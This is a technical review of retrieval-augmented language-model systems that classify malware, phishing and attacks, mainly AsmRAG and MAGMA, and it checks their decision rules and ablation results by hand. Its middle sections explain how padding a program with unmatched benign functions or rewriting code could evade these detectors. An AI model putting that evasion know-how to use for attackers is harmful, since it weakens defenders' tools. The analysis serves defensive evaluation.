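# Grounding Language-Model Threat Classification in a Verified Knowledge Base

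## How retrieval ties a language model's verdict to known threats

Threat classification is the task of judging whether a program, software package, email or log entry is malicious, and often what kind of threat it is. Security tools have long used signatures, hand-written rules and trained classifiers for this task. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can also do it because they can process both code and prose, and they can explain their reasons. A model given only the suspicious item has to rely on what it retained from training, called its parametric memory. In retrieval-augmented classification, software first searches a knowledge base, a curated store of labelled examples or descriptions, for the entries most like the new item, and the judgement starts from those entries.

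The wider technique, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), fetches stored material relevant to an input and puts it in the language model's prompt. Dai, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Attack Investigation Approach Leveraging Threat-Knowledge-Augmented Large Language Models*, describe it in two steps. A search picks the few stored documents most similar to the query, and the model then writes its answer from the query and those documents. When a new threat appears, someone adds an entry to the store instead of retraining the model.

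Models that work from memory alone tend to get the reasons wrong more often than the verdict. Ryan, Khalil and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages*, gave 13 models packages from PyPI, the public repository of Python software, and set two tasks. In detection, the model says whether a package is malicious. In identification, it names the indicators, the particular pieces of code that make the package harmful, from a list of 47 types. The models caught most malicious packages but often flagged safe ones. On a score from 0 to 1 they reached 0.69 for the broad category of bad behaviour and only 0.48 for the specific indicators, and they reported indicators that the packages did not contain. Inventions of this sort, stated as fact, go by the name of hallucination. (The detection result rests on just 10 malicious and 93 harmless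 packages; identification used all 370 malicious ones. Twelve of the models were open ones, and the thirteenth, GPT-4.1, dates from April 2025, so stronger models may well do better.)

A wrong reason matters even when the verdict is right, because someone has to act on the finding. *Is "Knowing It's Malicious Enough?" (2025)* argues that analysts need concrete code evidence for each malicious behaviour as well as the verdict.

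### Similarity and error rates

Searching by likeness needs a measure of likeness. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text or code, and a dedicated embedding model produces these lists in such a way that similar items get similar ones. The usual comparison is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings q and v:

sim(q, v) = (q · v) / (‖q‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity divides the dot product of two embeddings (the sum of their entry-by-entry products) by the product of their lengths. For example, the two-number embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. The embeddings (3, 4) and (6, 8) score exactly 1 because they point the same way and the score doesn't depend on length.

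The search returns the k stored entries most similar to the query, called its nearest neighbours. Some systems also set a similarity threshold, the minimum similarity an entry needs to be returned. Without one, a search for ten neighbours always returns ten, however little they resemble the query.

Recall is the share of malicious items that a system flags, and precision is the share of flagged items that are malicious. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the system flags. Precision, unlike recall and the false-positive rate, depends heavily on how common threats are. Ryan and colleagues estimate that PyPI holds about 73 harmless packages for every malicious one. At that ratio, a detector that caught every malicious package and flagged 1% of the harmless ones would raise 0.73 false alarms for each true one, so its precision would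 be about 58%.

### A program's route through AsmRAG

Karbab's *AsmRAG* (2026) detects malicious Windows programs using a knowledge base of individual functions, the self-contained routines that make up a program. A disassembler translates a program's machine code into assembly code, a readable notation with one line per processor instruction. Malware authors can vary those lines in many ways without changing what the program does. In Karbab's example, a loop scrambles data with the constant 0x5A. A disguised copy uses a different register (one of the processor's named storage slots), writes the constant as 90, the same number in decimal, and adds an instruction that does nothing. A literal comparison of the two listings fails to match them, although the loops do identical work. AsmRAG assumes that an embedding model pre-trained on large amounts of code will place both versions close together.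 Every verdict therefore depends on the similarity that model computes, even though the facts about known malware come from the knowledge base.

The dataset contains 40,814 programs, 16,694 malicious and 24,120 harmless, which is a much higher share of malware than on an ordinary computer. The malware comes from two public collections, SOREL-20M and VirusShare, and spans 17 families, or groups of malicious programs with shared code or ancestry. The harmless programs come from clean Windows installations and from sites such as SourceForge and GitHub. The 70% of programs first seen before June 2022 make up the knowledge base, and the newer ones are used for tuning and testing.

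One of the test programs is a heavily disguised member of the Ramnit family. EMBER, a conventional classifier that works from whole-file statistics, passed it as harmless. AsmRAG takes it through these steps:

1. Ghidra, a free tool from the US National Security Agency, splits the program into functions and lists the assembly code of each.
2. A filter discards boilerplate, here the standard library functions that harmless and harmful programs share.
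3. A light clean-up replaces absolute memory addresses, which change for reasons unrelated to the logic, with a placeholder. Register names and constants stay, since they can point to a particular algorithm or compiler.
4. Qwen3-Embedding, an off-the-shelf embedding model, turns each remaining function into a list of 4,096 numbers.
5. For each function, a search returns the k most similar functions in the knowledge base, malicious or harmless.
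6. The neighbours vote, closer ones with more weight. A function gets a flag if the similarity-weighted share of malicious neighbours exceeds the vote threshold, and the program counts as malicious if enough of its functions carry a flag.
7. The neighbours of the flagged functions also settle the family: the one with the largest total similarity wins, here Ramnit.

At this point the verdict exists, and no language model has written a word. The rest is explanation. An analyst cannot read every function, so AsmRAG selects one to show, the anchor function: the flagged function whose neighbours from the winning family have the largest total similarity. Karbab deliberately avoids taking the closest single match, since a dull string-handling routine can match a stored one almost perfectly. (The paper's pseudocode appears to do exactly that, though, by keeping a running maximum over each function's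 nearest relative in the family. Which version produced the results is unclear.)

The anchor's nearest neighbour in the family serves as the "proof". A language model, GPT-OSS 20B, receives both listings and is told to ignore superficial differences and explain the logic they share. For the Ramnit program, the proof was an undisguised routine from a 2021 sample. According to the explanation, both functions search the running process's memory for kernel32.dll, a core Windows library, then hash the names in its function table with the ROR-13 algorithm until they find a particular function. A program that does this can use Windows functions without listing their names in its own file, where a scanner might look for them. If an analyst reads the explanation and confirms the detection, the system adds the anchor's embedding to the knowledge base under its family label so that it can match later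 variants.

Karbab judges the search step by Recall@k, the share of queries for which at least one of the k neighbours is from the right family, and designs for k = 20. One good match among the twenty is enough for the explanation, but the vote is more demanding because all twenty neighbours count.

### The same program in MAGMA

A month later, *Quantifiable Uncertainty* (Karbab, 2026) described a second system, MAGMA, with a corpus of the same size and sources. MAGMA represents each function both as assembly code and as pseudocode, a reconstruction of the function in something close to C. An attacker who swaps instructions changes the assembly but usually not the pseudocode, while the assembly preserves details that the pseudocode loses. MAGMA embeds both and joins the two embeddings into one query.

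MAGMA then discards functions with fewer than ten instructions or very simple branching and keeps the five most complex of the rest, whereas AsmRAG embeds every function that passes its library filter. Five is a small sample of a program that may have a thousand functions, but the limit saves time. Even with five, a program takes about 42 seconds, of which the language model accounts for 31.5.

For each of the five functions, the search returns up to five malicious and up to five harmless neighbours, each with a similarity of at least 0.70. These limits keep the more common class from crowding out the other. They also make a count of labels nearly useless, so the evidence has to come from how close each side's neighbours are and what the code does.

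MAGMA uses the language model before reaching a verdict. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, receives the suspicious function along with the retrieved ones and answers malicious or benign. It does this five times with the same prompt, at a temperature of 0.7, which adds some randomness to the choice of each word. Karbab calls the five runs agents, and the paper's introduction describes them as specialising in structure, intent and attribution, but the method samples one model five times. A rule outside the model then combines the answers with how similar the retrieved functions are to the suspicious one. MAGMA gives a verdict when the answers broadly agree, but refers the program to a human analyst without a verdict when they split three to two.

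The timing figures count five runs per function, or 25 per program, but the pseudocode has five per program. Karbab does not explain how the answers for separate functions would combine.

The paper's case study is an unfamiliar variant of LockBit, a ransomware family that encrypts victims' files and demands payment. MalConv, a neural network that reads raw bytes, rated it benign with 99.2% confidence. One MAGMA run answered "malicious" because a retrieved function strongly matched known ransomware encryption loops. Another found no sign of contact with an attacker's server and answered "benign". A third answered "suspicious", which is not one of the two permitted answers. Karbab reports a disagreement score of about 0.97, which corresponds to a three-to-two split among five runs, so the three runs shown are either a selection or a schematic. In either case, the outcome was a referral.

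### Deciding and explaining

AsmRAG and MAGMA both pair a language model with a store of known code, but only in MAGMA does the model affect the verdict. AsmRAG derives its verdict from the retrieved neighbours and uses the model to explain it, so removing the explanation step would not change any verdict. In MAGMA, the model produces the verdict after reading the neighbours.

AsmRAG's language model may misdescribe a function, but it cannot cause a false alarm or correct a verdict based on bad neighbours, even when the mistake would be obvious to a reader of the code. MAGMA's model can overrule misleading neighbours, but it can also disregard good ones and rely on what it learned in training. Karbab overstates the effect of retrieval by writing that it bounds the analysis strictly to known, verified threat intelligence. The prompt supplies evidence, but nothing in the pipeline removes what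 the model learned in training. Agreement among five runs of one model measures how consistent it is on a given input, but the runs share its blind spots and can all be wrong.

The two designs also produce different kinds of reasons. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects the process that led to the prediction, and Choi (2026) notes in *MARS* that a plausible rationale from a model does not establish faithfulness. AsmRAG's explanation cannot be a full account of its verdict, because the verdict came from the neighbours of all the functions and the explanation covers only one pair. It is better read as one piece of the evidence. MAGMA gives reasons with its answers, but whether those reasons produced the answers is an open question.

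MARS has no knowledge base, but it tests a third way to divide the work. The language model makes claims about a program, each with a category (such as suspicious use of system functions) and a severity from 1 to 5, and a fixed rule turns them into a score and then a verdict. Choi compared this with asking the model for the verdict directly, using 1,195 Windows and Linux programs, six models and identical evidence. Asking directly was more accurate for every model, by 3.7 to 20.9 percentage points. However, the claims let Choi see what each one contributed to the score and rescore old cases under a new rule without calling the model again, even for two models that their provider had since withdrawn. It is hard to say how much of the accuracy gap comes from the arrangement and how much from this particular rule. Choi fixed the weights in advance, and a claim about cryptography or encoding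 has a weight of 8.0 while no other category exceeds 2.2, although plenty of harmless software uses encryption.

### What the knowledge base holds and who verified it

All of this depends on the stored labels being right, and "verified" covers very different practices. AsmRAG labels whole files and counts a function as malicious if it came from a malicious program and was not removed by the library filter. No analyst reads the functions one by one during the initial build. Karbab notes that about 98% of the code in a typical malware sample is benign, so a function that inherits its file's label will often be mislabeled. Human confirmation happens only when new anchors are added to the store, and the analyst then reviews the language model's own explanation.

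Karbab describes MAGMA's knowledge base as "analyst-verified" in the design, but for the experiments built it from labelled programs and kept the complex functions. The labels have the same origin as AsmRAG's, except that Karbab also mapped the VirusShare labels onto SOREL-20M's scheme.

A store can also hold written descriptions of attacks, and Karbab contrasts retrieving these with AsmRAG's retrieval of implementations. *CyberRAG* (Blefari, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) covers three web attacks: SQL injection, which smuggles database commands into an input field; cross-site scripting, which plants a script in a page that other people open; and template injection, which gets a web server to execute input as code. Its documents come from PortSwigger's Web Security Academy, an established teaching site, and are sorted into one collection per attack. Three trained classifiers propose a type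 of attack. A language model then checks the proposal against the retrieved text, may reject it as a false alarm, and writes the report. The documents count as verified because their publisher is trusted. They describe what SQL injection looks like, but no collection covers harmless traffic that resembles it.

*Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Explainable Malware Analysis* (2026) uses a knowledge base of 26 documents, including MITRE ATT&CK (a public catalogue of attackers' techniques), lists of malware families, and the manuals for VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus engines. The model only explains an existing malware report.

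Two phishing detectors use retrieved examples differently because one stores only phishing emails and the other only legitimate ones. Nicklas, Ventulett and Conrad (2024), in *Enhancing Phishing Email Detection with Context-Augmented Open Large Language Models*, store 2,900 real phishing emails from a public collection called Phishing Pot. The five nearest examples go into the prompt, labelled as phishing, and the model decides whether the new email is phishing. Al Barwani, Korba and Anwar (2026), in *User-Centric Phishing Detection*, store legitimate mail from the mailboxes of consenting users. Their system retrieves the five most similar messages and adds reputation reports on the sender's domain and any links, so that the model can recognise when a message that looks odd in general is normal for that user. Neither system could classify by a vote among neighbours, as AsmRAG does, because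 every neighbour has the same label. The first system's labels come from membership of a public collection, while the second's depend largely on where a message was found, so a phishing email that slipped into a mailbox would pass for legitimate unless someone caught it.

The tie to known threats is loosest in intrusion investigation, where the items are system logs. Dai and colleagues start from reliable public records of past attacks that list the malicious files, processes and addresses involved. A language model then divides each record into phases, names each phase, summarises its behaviour and predicts what came before and after. These annotations enter the knowledge base without an analyst's review, and a language model later reasons from them as threat knowledge during an investigation.

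## What the decision rules imply before any experiment

Given a store and its labels, AsmRAG computes its verdict from similarities, and MAGMA also uses five answers from a language model. Readers can therefore check the rules of both systems by hand, and some of the results differ from Karbab's description of the rules. The formulas and thresholds are Karbab's, but the worked examples are new calculations from what the papers print.

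### AsmRAG's vote on a function

AsmRAG scores each function by the share of similarity that comes from malicious neighbours:

α = (total similarity of the malicious neighbours) / (total similarity of all k neighbours)

The rule flags a function if its score α is above the vote threshold of 0.70. Suppose a search returns four neighbours, three malicious ones at similarities of 0.92, 0.90 and 0.86 and a benign one at 0.88. Then α is 2.68 / 3.56 = 0.75, and the function is flagged. If the 0.86 neighbour was mislabelled and is benign, correcting its label lowers α to 1.82 / 3.56 = 0.51. The function is then no longer flagged, although the function itself has not changed. Such labelling errors are likely because functions inherit their labels from files.

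An unweighted count would have given almost the same scores, 0.75 and 0.50, because the weights are all about the same size. Embedding models tend to produce similarities that are close together. Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, explains that training crowds embeddings into a narrow region, so even unrelated sentences can have a high cosine. Those models were for ordinary text, but the similarities of MAGMA's retrieved functions are also close together, with a mean of 0.847 and a standard deviation of 0.042.

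With AsmRAG's twenty neighbours, the effect of the weights is easy to pin down. If m of the k neighbours are malicious, with average similarity a, and the rest average b, then

α = ma / (ma + (k − m)b)

If every similarity lies between 0.80 and 0.95, fifteen malicious neighbours out of twenty always produce a flag, and thirteen never do. With fourteen, the unweighted malicious share is exactly 0.70, so the flag depends on whether the malicious neighbours are closer on average than the benign ones.

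Karbab justifies the weights by contrasting a neighbour at 0.99, nearly an exact match, with a loose one at 0.60. But the near-exact match counts only 1.65 times as much. A function with one malicious neighbour at 0.99 and nineteen benign ones at 0.60 scores 0.99 / 12.39 = 0.08. With these similarities, at least twelve of the twenty neighbours would have to be malicious near-copies for the function to be flagged.

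This caution keeps a single look-alike from triggering a flag, but it also keeps a rare malicious routine from winning the vote, however exact its match. The rule also weakens Karbab's claim that adding a confirmed function to the store immediately improves detection of similar samples, because one new entry supplies only one of the twelve.

The family is also chosen by total similarity, so a family with more neighbours can win over one with closer neighbours. Nine neighbours at 0.85 (total 7.65) outscore eight at 0.95 (total 7.60). A family with many stored functions has more chances to appear among the neighbours, and the store is lopsided, since the dataset has 1,671 Virlock programs and 57 from FpuJunk.

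Karbab also tested a version of MAGMA that drops the language model and uses this weighted vote alone. When the balanced search returns five malicious and five benign neighbours, the score is a / (a + b), where a and b are the mean similarities of the malicious and benign neighbours. Because every similarity is at least 0.70, the score lies between 0.41 and 0.59, so AsmRAG's threshold of 0.70 would never flag anything in this case. MAGMA's version uses 0.50 instead. A score outside that range is possible only when one side has fewer than five neighbours above the similarity threshold. For example, five malicious and three benign neighbours at equal similarity score 0.63.

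### How harmless code dilutes the count

A program's score is the share of its functions that carry a flag:

Ω = (flagged functions) / (all functions left after the library filter)

AsmRAG classifies the program as malicious if Ω is above 0.15. Karbab argues that averaging the raw scores of all functions would let benign code dilute the signal, and that Ω "actively resists" an attacker who pads a small payload with benign code.

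The formula does not support this claim. A program with 20 flagged functions out of 100 scores 0.20 and is classified as malicious. Adding 40 harmless functions lowers the score to 20/140 = 0.14, which is classified as benign, and 34 would be enough. The attacker only has to add functions that do not get flagged, without changing the malicious code. An average of raw scores would fall by the same factor, 100/140, if the added functions scored zero. Counting only flagged functions keeps mildly suspicious ones out of the numerator, but padding still increases the denominator.

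How much padding an attacker needs depends on the program's initial share. The Ramnit sample in Karbab's walkthrough had a share of 0.98, so it would have to grow to more than 6.5 times its number of functions to fall below 0.15. Programs with a small payload inside a lot of other code are the ones at risk.

Karbab's reply is that library code never reaches the count. The filter compares each function f with an index of known library functions and discards it if

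max sim(f, l) > 0.95

where l runs over the index and 0.95 is the filter threshold. The index comes from compiled copies of standard libraries such as glibc, OpenSSL, zlib and Boost. Padding made of OpenSSL functions would therefore drop out before the division, which does answer a lazy attacker.

It does not answer one who copies functions from an open-source text editor, generates harmless routines, or rewrites library code until its similarity falls below 0.95. Nor does it help when someone hides a payload inside a legitimate application, because most of the application's own code is not library code. (The paper's pseudocode is weaker still. It checks each function's hash, a fingerprint of its exact bytes, against a blocklist, which is the method that the text rejects as brittle. If that is what ran, a recompiled copy of OpenSSL could count as padding too.)

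Karbab says that AsmRAG detects threats in programs dominated by "90% benign code". If that means 10 malicious functions in 100, the malicious share is 0.10, which is below the 0.15 threshold, so the verdict is benign. The filter would have to remove 34 of the 90 harmless functions to raise the share above 0.15, since 10 / 66 = 0.152. At the chosen setting, the filter shrank the knowledge base by 22.1%. Removing 22 harmless functions here gives 10 / 78 = 0.13, which is still benign. The claim could hold if the 90% refers to bytes, because a few large harmless functions can fill most of a file.

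The gap is wider if 98% of the code is benign, which Karbab considers typical of malware. With 2 harmful functions in 100, the filter would have to remove 87 of the 98 harmless ones. AsmRAG most likely still detects malware because of the inherited labels. Harmless routines in a malicious program often match copies in stored malware of the same family, and those copies are labeled malicious. That would also explain how the Ramnit sample reached 0.98. If so, Ω measures how much of a program's code has previously appeared mainly in malware, whether or not that code is harmful. This is a useful signal, but new harmless code still lowers Ω.

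An absolute count of flagged functions would resist padding, but it would make large harmless programs more likely to be misclassified. On the validation data, AsmRAG wrongly flagged 0.8% of harmless functions. At that rate, a harmless program with 2,500 functions would have about 20 false flags, as many as the malicious program in the example above, while its flagged share would stay near 0.008.

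The share has the opposite problem with small programs. If six functions survive the filter, one flag makes the share 1/6 = 0.17, which is enough for a malicious verdict. If errors are independent, a harmless program of that size has a 4.7% chance of a false alarm.

### MAGMA's two scores

MAGMA computes two numbers from the model's five answers. Let p be the share of the answers that say "malicious", and W the similarity of the retrieved functions to the suspicious one. Then

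evidence strength = p × W

conflict score = −[p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)]

The conflict score is the Shannon entropy of the votes, a standard measure of uncertainty that is 0 when all five agree and would reach 1 at an even split. Karbab does not define W exactly, so the examples here use the average similarity of the retrieved functions.

The program is malicious if the evidence strength is above 0.60 and the conflict score below 0.80. It is benign if the strength is below 0.40 and the conflict score below 0.80. Anything else is uncertain and goes to an analyst. Five voters can produce only six results:

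| "Malicious" answers | Conflict score | Evidence strength | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0 | W | malicious if W > 0.60; benign if W < 0.40; otherwise uncertain |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.8 W | malicious if W > 0.75; benign if W < 0.50; otherwise uncertain |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.6 W | uncertain |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.4 W | uncertain |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.2 W | benign |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | benign |

There are only three possible conflict scores, so there are only three policies for the conflict threshold. Any setting up to 0.72 accepts unanimous votes alone. Any setting above that and up to 0.97 also accepts four-to-one votes, and a higher one accepts everything. Karbab lists 0.50, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90 as the values tried, which amounts to two policies, each tried twice. (Pooling the 25 answers for a program's five functions would allow thirteen scores and make the settings differ more, but the paper defines the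 score over five.)

Under the printed rule, loosening the conflict threshold cannot add a false positive. A three-to-two vote for "malicious" has an evidence strength of 0.6 W, which can never exceed 0.60, so it stays uncertain at any conflict threshold. The only new verdicts come from programs with two "malicious" answers, and those verdicts are benign. This makes it hard to explain Karbab's reported result that loosening the threshold from 0.80 to 0.95 or more doubled the false-positive rate, from 1.6% to 3.2%.

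Karbab also reports average conflict scores of 0.82 for false positives and 0.86 for false negatives, although the rule refers every program that scores 0.80 or more. These averages may describe the votes before any referral. Otherwise, the experiments used a different rule from the one in the paper.

### What similarity contributes to MAGMA's verdict

Karbab multiplies by W to prevent "hallucinated consensus", in which all five runs agree that a program is malicious without any real proof. A low W is supposed to hold that verdict back. In the table, five "malicious" answers with a W of 0.50 give an uncertain result, which is sensible. With a W of 0.35, they give an evidence strength of 0.35 and a conflict score of 0, so the rule classifies the program as benign. As the evidence gets weaker, the benign verdict becomes more confident, even though all five runs answered "malicious".

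The formula multiplies its terms, so evidence strength can be low either because the runs detected no threat or because the store held nothing similar.

MAGMA's similarity threshold hides the problem most of the time because it keeps W at 0.70 or more whenever the search finds anything. A unanimous "malicious" vote then always clears the 0.60 bar, even though W was meant to let weak retrieval overrule it. W can still affect only four-to-one votes for "malicious", and only when W is between 0.70 and 0.75, more than two standard deviations below the reported mean of 0.847. In practice, the rule is close to a plain count in which four or five "malicious" answers mean malicious, none or one means benign, and two or three mean a referral.

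W also doesn't measure resemblance to malware, because MAGMA retrieves benign neighbours as well as malicious ones. A program that closely resembles known harmless code gets a high W too.

Karbab advises organisations with high security needs to raise the upper bound to 0.85 and lower the lower one to 0.20, so that both blocking and clearing a program need near-unanimous evidence. With the higher upper bound, four-to-one votes can no longer produce a malicious verdict, and with a mean similarity of 0.847, roughly half of the unanimous ones would become referrals. Lowering the lower bound changes nothing, because a program with one "malicious" answer has an evidence strength of 0.2 W, which is below 0.20 for any W below 1. The organisation would therefore block fewer programs automatically and clear suspicious ones as readily as before.

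### When nothing in the store matches

AsmRAG sets no minimum similarity, and its vote is a ratio, so the score doesn't reflect how close the neighbours are overall. Halving all the similarities in the four-neighbour example leaves the score at 0.75. An unfamiliar function's score therefore depends on the labels of its nearest neighbours, however dissimilar they are.

About 41% of the programs in the dataset are malicious. If the twenty neighbours were drawn at random at that rate, the chance of fifteen or more being malicious would be around 0.2%. This estimate is rough because real neighbours are not independent and Karbab does not report the malicious share by function. An unfamiliar function will therefore nearly always go unflagged and count in the denominator as harmless, and a program made entirely of such functions gets a benign verdict. Karbab concedes that AsmRAG struggles with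 malware that shares no logic with the store, and suggests that the embedding model might still detect anomalous behaviour, but neither formula includes a term for such behaviour.

The paper does not specify what happens when MAGMA's search returns no neighbours, which leaves W undefined. If the software sets W to zero, five "malicious" answers produce a benign verdict, which the similarity threshold otherwise prevents. Karbab treats similarities above 0.70 for every neighbour in the tests as a sign of good retrieval, but the threshold guarantees this, and the figure would omit functions with no neighbours. Five "benign" answers clear the program whatever W is, because W is multiplied by zero. A model that has found no relevant evidence and is relying on its training can therefore clear an unfamiliar program.

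The general mistake is to treat "no match" as "harmless". A failed search shows only that the store has nothing similar, and what that means depends on what the store holds. A message without close neighbours looks innocent in the phishing detector of Nicklas and colleagues, which stores only phishing emails, but odd in that of Al Barwani and colleagues, which stores a user's legitimate mail. *ProvAgent* (2026), a system for investigating intrusions, also compares suspicious items with stored benign behaviour. Its instructions to the language model include a warning that a mismatch does not automatically indicate an anomaly.

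Classifying a package as harmless when it matches nothing in the store is reasonable because most software is harmless, but attackers can exploit this rule by rewriting their code until it stops matching. Ryan and colleagues estimate that PyPI has 73 harmless packages for each malicious one. Suppose that 60% of the harmless packages and 10% of the malicious ones match nothing in the store. Among the unmatched packages, harmless ones then outnumber malicious ones by 438 to 1. If all attackers rewrote their code to avoid matching, the ratio would fall to 44 to 1, and the system would automatically clear every malicious package.

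Older security tools distinguish harmless inputs from unknown ones. In VirusTotal's *File Analyses*, "harmless" means that an antivirus engine rates the file as not malicious, and "undetected" means that it gives no opinion. For web addresses, VirusTotal's *Reports* distinguish a clean site from an unrated one, which the security company never reviewed. On its *False Positive Contacts* page, VirusTotal warns that "0/60 doesn't always mean good". The threat-feed look-ups in *LEGION* (2026), a benchmark for language agents that investigate attacks, return "malicious" or "unknown" for a domain or file, never "benign". By contrast, the verdict prompt of *RAVEN* (2026), a retrieval-based classifier of web attacks, allows only "BENIGN" or "MALICIOUS", so even an input unlike anything in its knowledge base must get one of those labels.

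### A separate no-match outcome

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for a classifier to decline to answer. Ambiguity rejection applies to an item in a region where the model cannot tell the classes apart, and novelty rejection applies to an item too unlike the training examples. MAGMA's conflict score is a form of ambiguity rejection. It detects split answers but not cases where all five agree without evidence.

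Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, build both refusals into one rule using conformal prediction, a method that outputs a set of plausible labels instead of a single one. For each label, the method tentatively assigns it to the new item and computes a p-value, the fraction of examples that are at least as strange as the new item would be under that label. A label stays in the set if its p-value exceeds a chosen error level ε. With ε = 0.05, there are three possible outcomes:

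- P-values of 0.40 for malicious and 0.01 for benign leave one label, so the verdict is malicious.
- P-values of 0.30 and 0.25 leave both labels, and the item is ambiguous.
- P-values of 0.02 and 0.01 leave none, and the item is novel.

The last two items both need a referral. An analyst might settle the ambiguous one by reading the code more closely, but the novel one needs new evidence and perhaps a new entry in the store.

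The true label is in the set with probability 1 − ε, but the error rate among actual verdicts can differ from ε. An empty set is always an error and a set with both labels never is, so that rate is (ε − share of empty sets) / (share of single-label sets). At ε = 0.05, if half the items are ambiguous and none are novel, the rate is 0.05 / 0.50 = 10%. The guarantee also assumes that the order of the examples doesn't matter, but this assumption fails when new malware differs from old malware. *Transcending Transcend* (2020) uses apparent violations to decide which samples a malware classifier should reject.

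A much simpler repair would work for AsmRAG and MAGMA. Before any vote, the system checks whether at least one stored function reaches a minimum similarity. If none does, it records "no match" separately from "harmless". MAGMA already has the minimum, so it needs only a one-line change to handle the empty case, and W can be removed from the formula.

AsmRAG would exclude unmatched functions from the denominator. The padded program has 20 flagged functions, 80 matched harmless ones and 40 additions that resemble nothing in the store, so its share would be 20 / 100 = 0.20 and it would again be classified as malicious. Padding with harmless code that matches the store would still evade detection. The system should also report how much of the program went unmatched. For example, if three of five matched functions are flagged, the share is 0.60, but referral is the better outcome if another 95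 functions matched nothing.

The check belongs before the language model, partly because it takes little compute and the model accounts for most of MAGMA's running time. Hendrickx and colleagues note that a separate filter also works with any classifier and makes it clear why there was no prediction. Relying on the model to abstain is also risky. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested three small models on question answering with explicit instructions to abstain when the evidence was insufficient. They answered at most 3% of the time when the retrieved text lacked the answer, but between 13.6% and 74.3% of the time when it included a fluent passage supporting a wrong answer. A weak neighbour with a confident "malicious" or "benign" label might similarly mislead a classifier, though MAGMA's model is several times larger and its task is different.

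The same cosine score can indicate different degrees of similarity in different embedding models. On 1,379 sentence pairs, Tacheny found that a threshold of 0.8 accepted 17.5% with one model and 84.5% with another, while people rated 24.5% of the pairs that similar. A minimum of 0.70 could therefore exclude nearly everything or nearly nothing, depending on the model, and anyone who replaces the model has to set the minimum again.

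A no-match outcome also takes time to handle, since plenty of harmless software is new, but it need not always go to a person. In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026), the language model chooses among four outcomes: malicious, benign, uncertain, and requires further investigation. The last sends the alert back for more data, for at most two rounds. An unmatched program could go to a sandbox, an isolated machine that runs it and records what it does, before it takes up an analyst's time.

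## Experiments with retrieval switched on and off

Researchers measure what retrieval contributes by running a system with and without it on the same test items. The comparison isolates the effect of retrieval only if the language model and the rest of the prompt stay the same. Several published comparisons also change the model, which partly explains why their results disagree.

### MAGMA with parts removed

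Karbab ran MAGMA in several reduced versions. One drops retrieval, so Gemma 3 27B receives only the suspicious functions and relies on what it learned in training. Another drops the language model and classifies by a similarity-weighted vote of the retrieved neighbours. The rest keep both and vary the number of model calls. The baselines are two conventional detectors, MalConv and ResNeXt+. ResNeXt+ is an image classifier that treats a program's bytes as a greyscale picture.

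| Configuration | F1 | Errors per 500 programs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language model alone | 79.6% | 102 |
| MalConv | 94.2% | 29 |
| Neighbours alone | 95.8% | 21 |
| Neighbours and one model call | 96.4% | 18 |
| ResNeXt+ | 97.1% | 14 |
| Neighbours and three model calls | 97.6% | 12 |
| Neighbours and five model calls | 98.4% | 8 |

Most of the gain comes from the neighbours. Replacing the language model with the neighbours' vote raises F1 by 16.2 points. Adding five model calls to the neighbours raises it by another 2.6 points and removes 13 of the remaining 21 errors per 500 programs, but increases the running time from about 4.5 to 42 seconds per program.

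The model's low score without retrieval is weak evidence about how well it understands malware, because it had to judge isolated functions, and an encryption loop can look much the same in ransomware and in a backup tool. The retrieved neighbours carry labels showing where similar code has appeared before. Karbab kept whole programs from appearing in both the knowledge base and the test set, but the same function can still occur in both. This is likely for families such as Neshta and Sality, which spread by attaching their code to other programs. The paper also doesn't describe how the version without retrieval reaches a verdict. MAGMA's usual rule needs a similarity score, which does not exist without retrieval, so Karbab must have used another rule.

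The test was probably much smaller than the 20% of the corpus, or about 8,160 programs, that Karbab sets aside for testing. The accuracy, precision and recall of every configuration except the model alone match whole numbers of errors among 250 malicious and 250 harmless programs. For example, the 95.2% recall with neighbours alone is 238 out of 250, and nine false alarms would give the 96.4% precision. If the test had 500 programs, the first model call fixed three errors, and MAGMA beat ResNeXt+ by six programs. Either difference could easily be chance. The drop from 21 errors with neighbours alone to 8 with five model calls is less likely to be chance.

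### How much of the remaining gain is referral

At the setting behind the 98.4%, MAGMA refers 4.2% of programs to an analyst, so it avoids some errors by not answering. Karbab also reports results for a looser and a stricter conflict threshold, the limit on how far the five model answers may disagree:

| Programs referred | False-positive rate | Share of malware missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 3.2% | 4.1% |
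| 4.2% (default) | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 14.8% | 0.3% | 0.5% |

These rates can be turned into counts. Suppose that half the programs are malicious and that the rates cover only programs that received a verdict. For every 1,000 programs, the outcomes are then:

| System | Correct | Wrong | Referred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neighbours alone | 958 | 42 | 0 |
| MAGMA, loose threshold | 959 | 36 | 5 |
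| MAGMA, default threshold | 943 | 15 | 42 |
| MAGMA, strict threshold | 849 | 3 | 148 |

When MAGMA refers almost no programs to an analyst, five model calls reach about 96.4% accuracy, the same as a single call and little better than the neighbours' vote. Roughly four fifths of the 2.6-point gain appears only when the default threshold refers more programs.

Those referrals are well aimed. Moving from the loose threshold to the default one refers 37 more programs, and about 21 of them would have received a wrong verdict. An analyst would be glad to have them. But on its own MAGMA then classifies fewer programs correctly than the vote does, 943 against 958, and the headline accuracy hides this because it leaves out the referred programs. (All of this takes the referral table at face value, although the printed decision rule cannot produce its extra false positives.)

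A fair comparison would let the neighbours' vote refer programs too. Karbab's measurements suggest it could do so sensibly. For functions that the vote misclassified, the winning side's share of the similarity was between 0.500 and 0.518. For correctly classified functions, it averaged 0.584 if they were malicious and 0.612 if they were harmless. Referring every function below 0.52 would catch all the mistakes, along with some correct verdicts, whose shares start at 0.508. Karbab proposes this cutoff for choosing which functions to send to the language model, but gives no error rates for it. If it also worked on whole programs, it would provide much of what the five model calls add in about a tenth of the time.

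### What the model already knows
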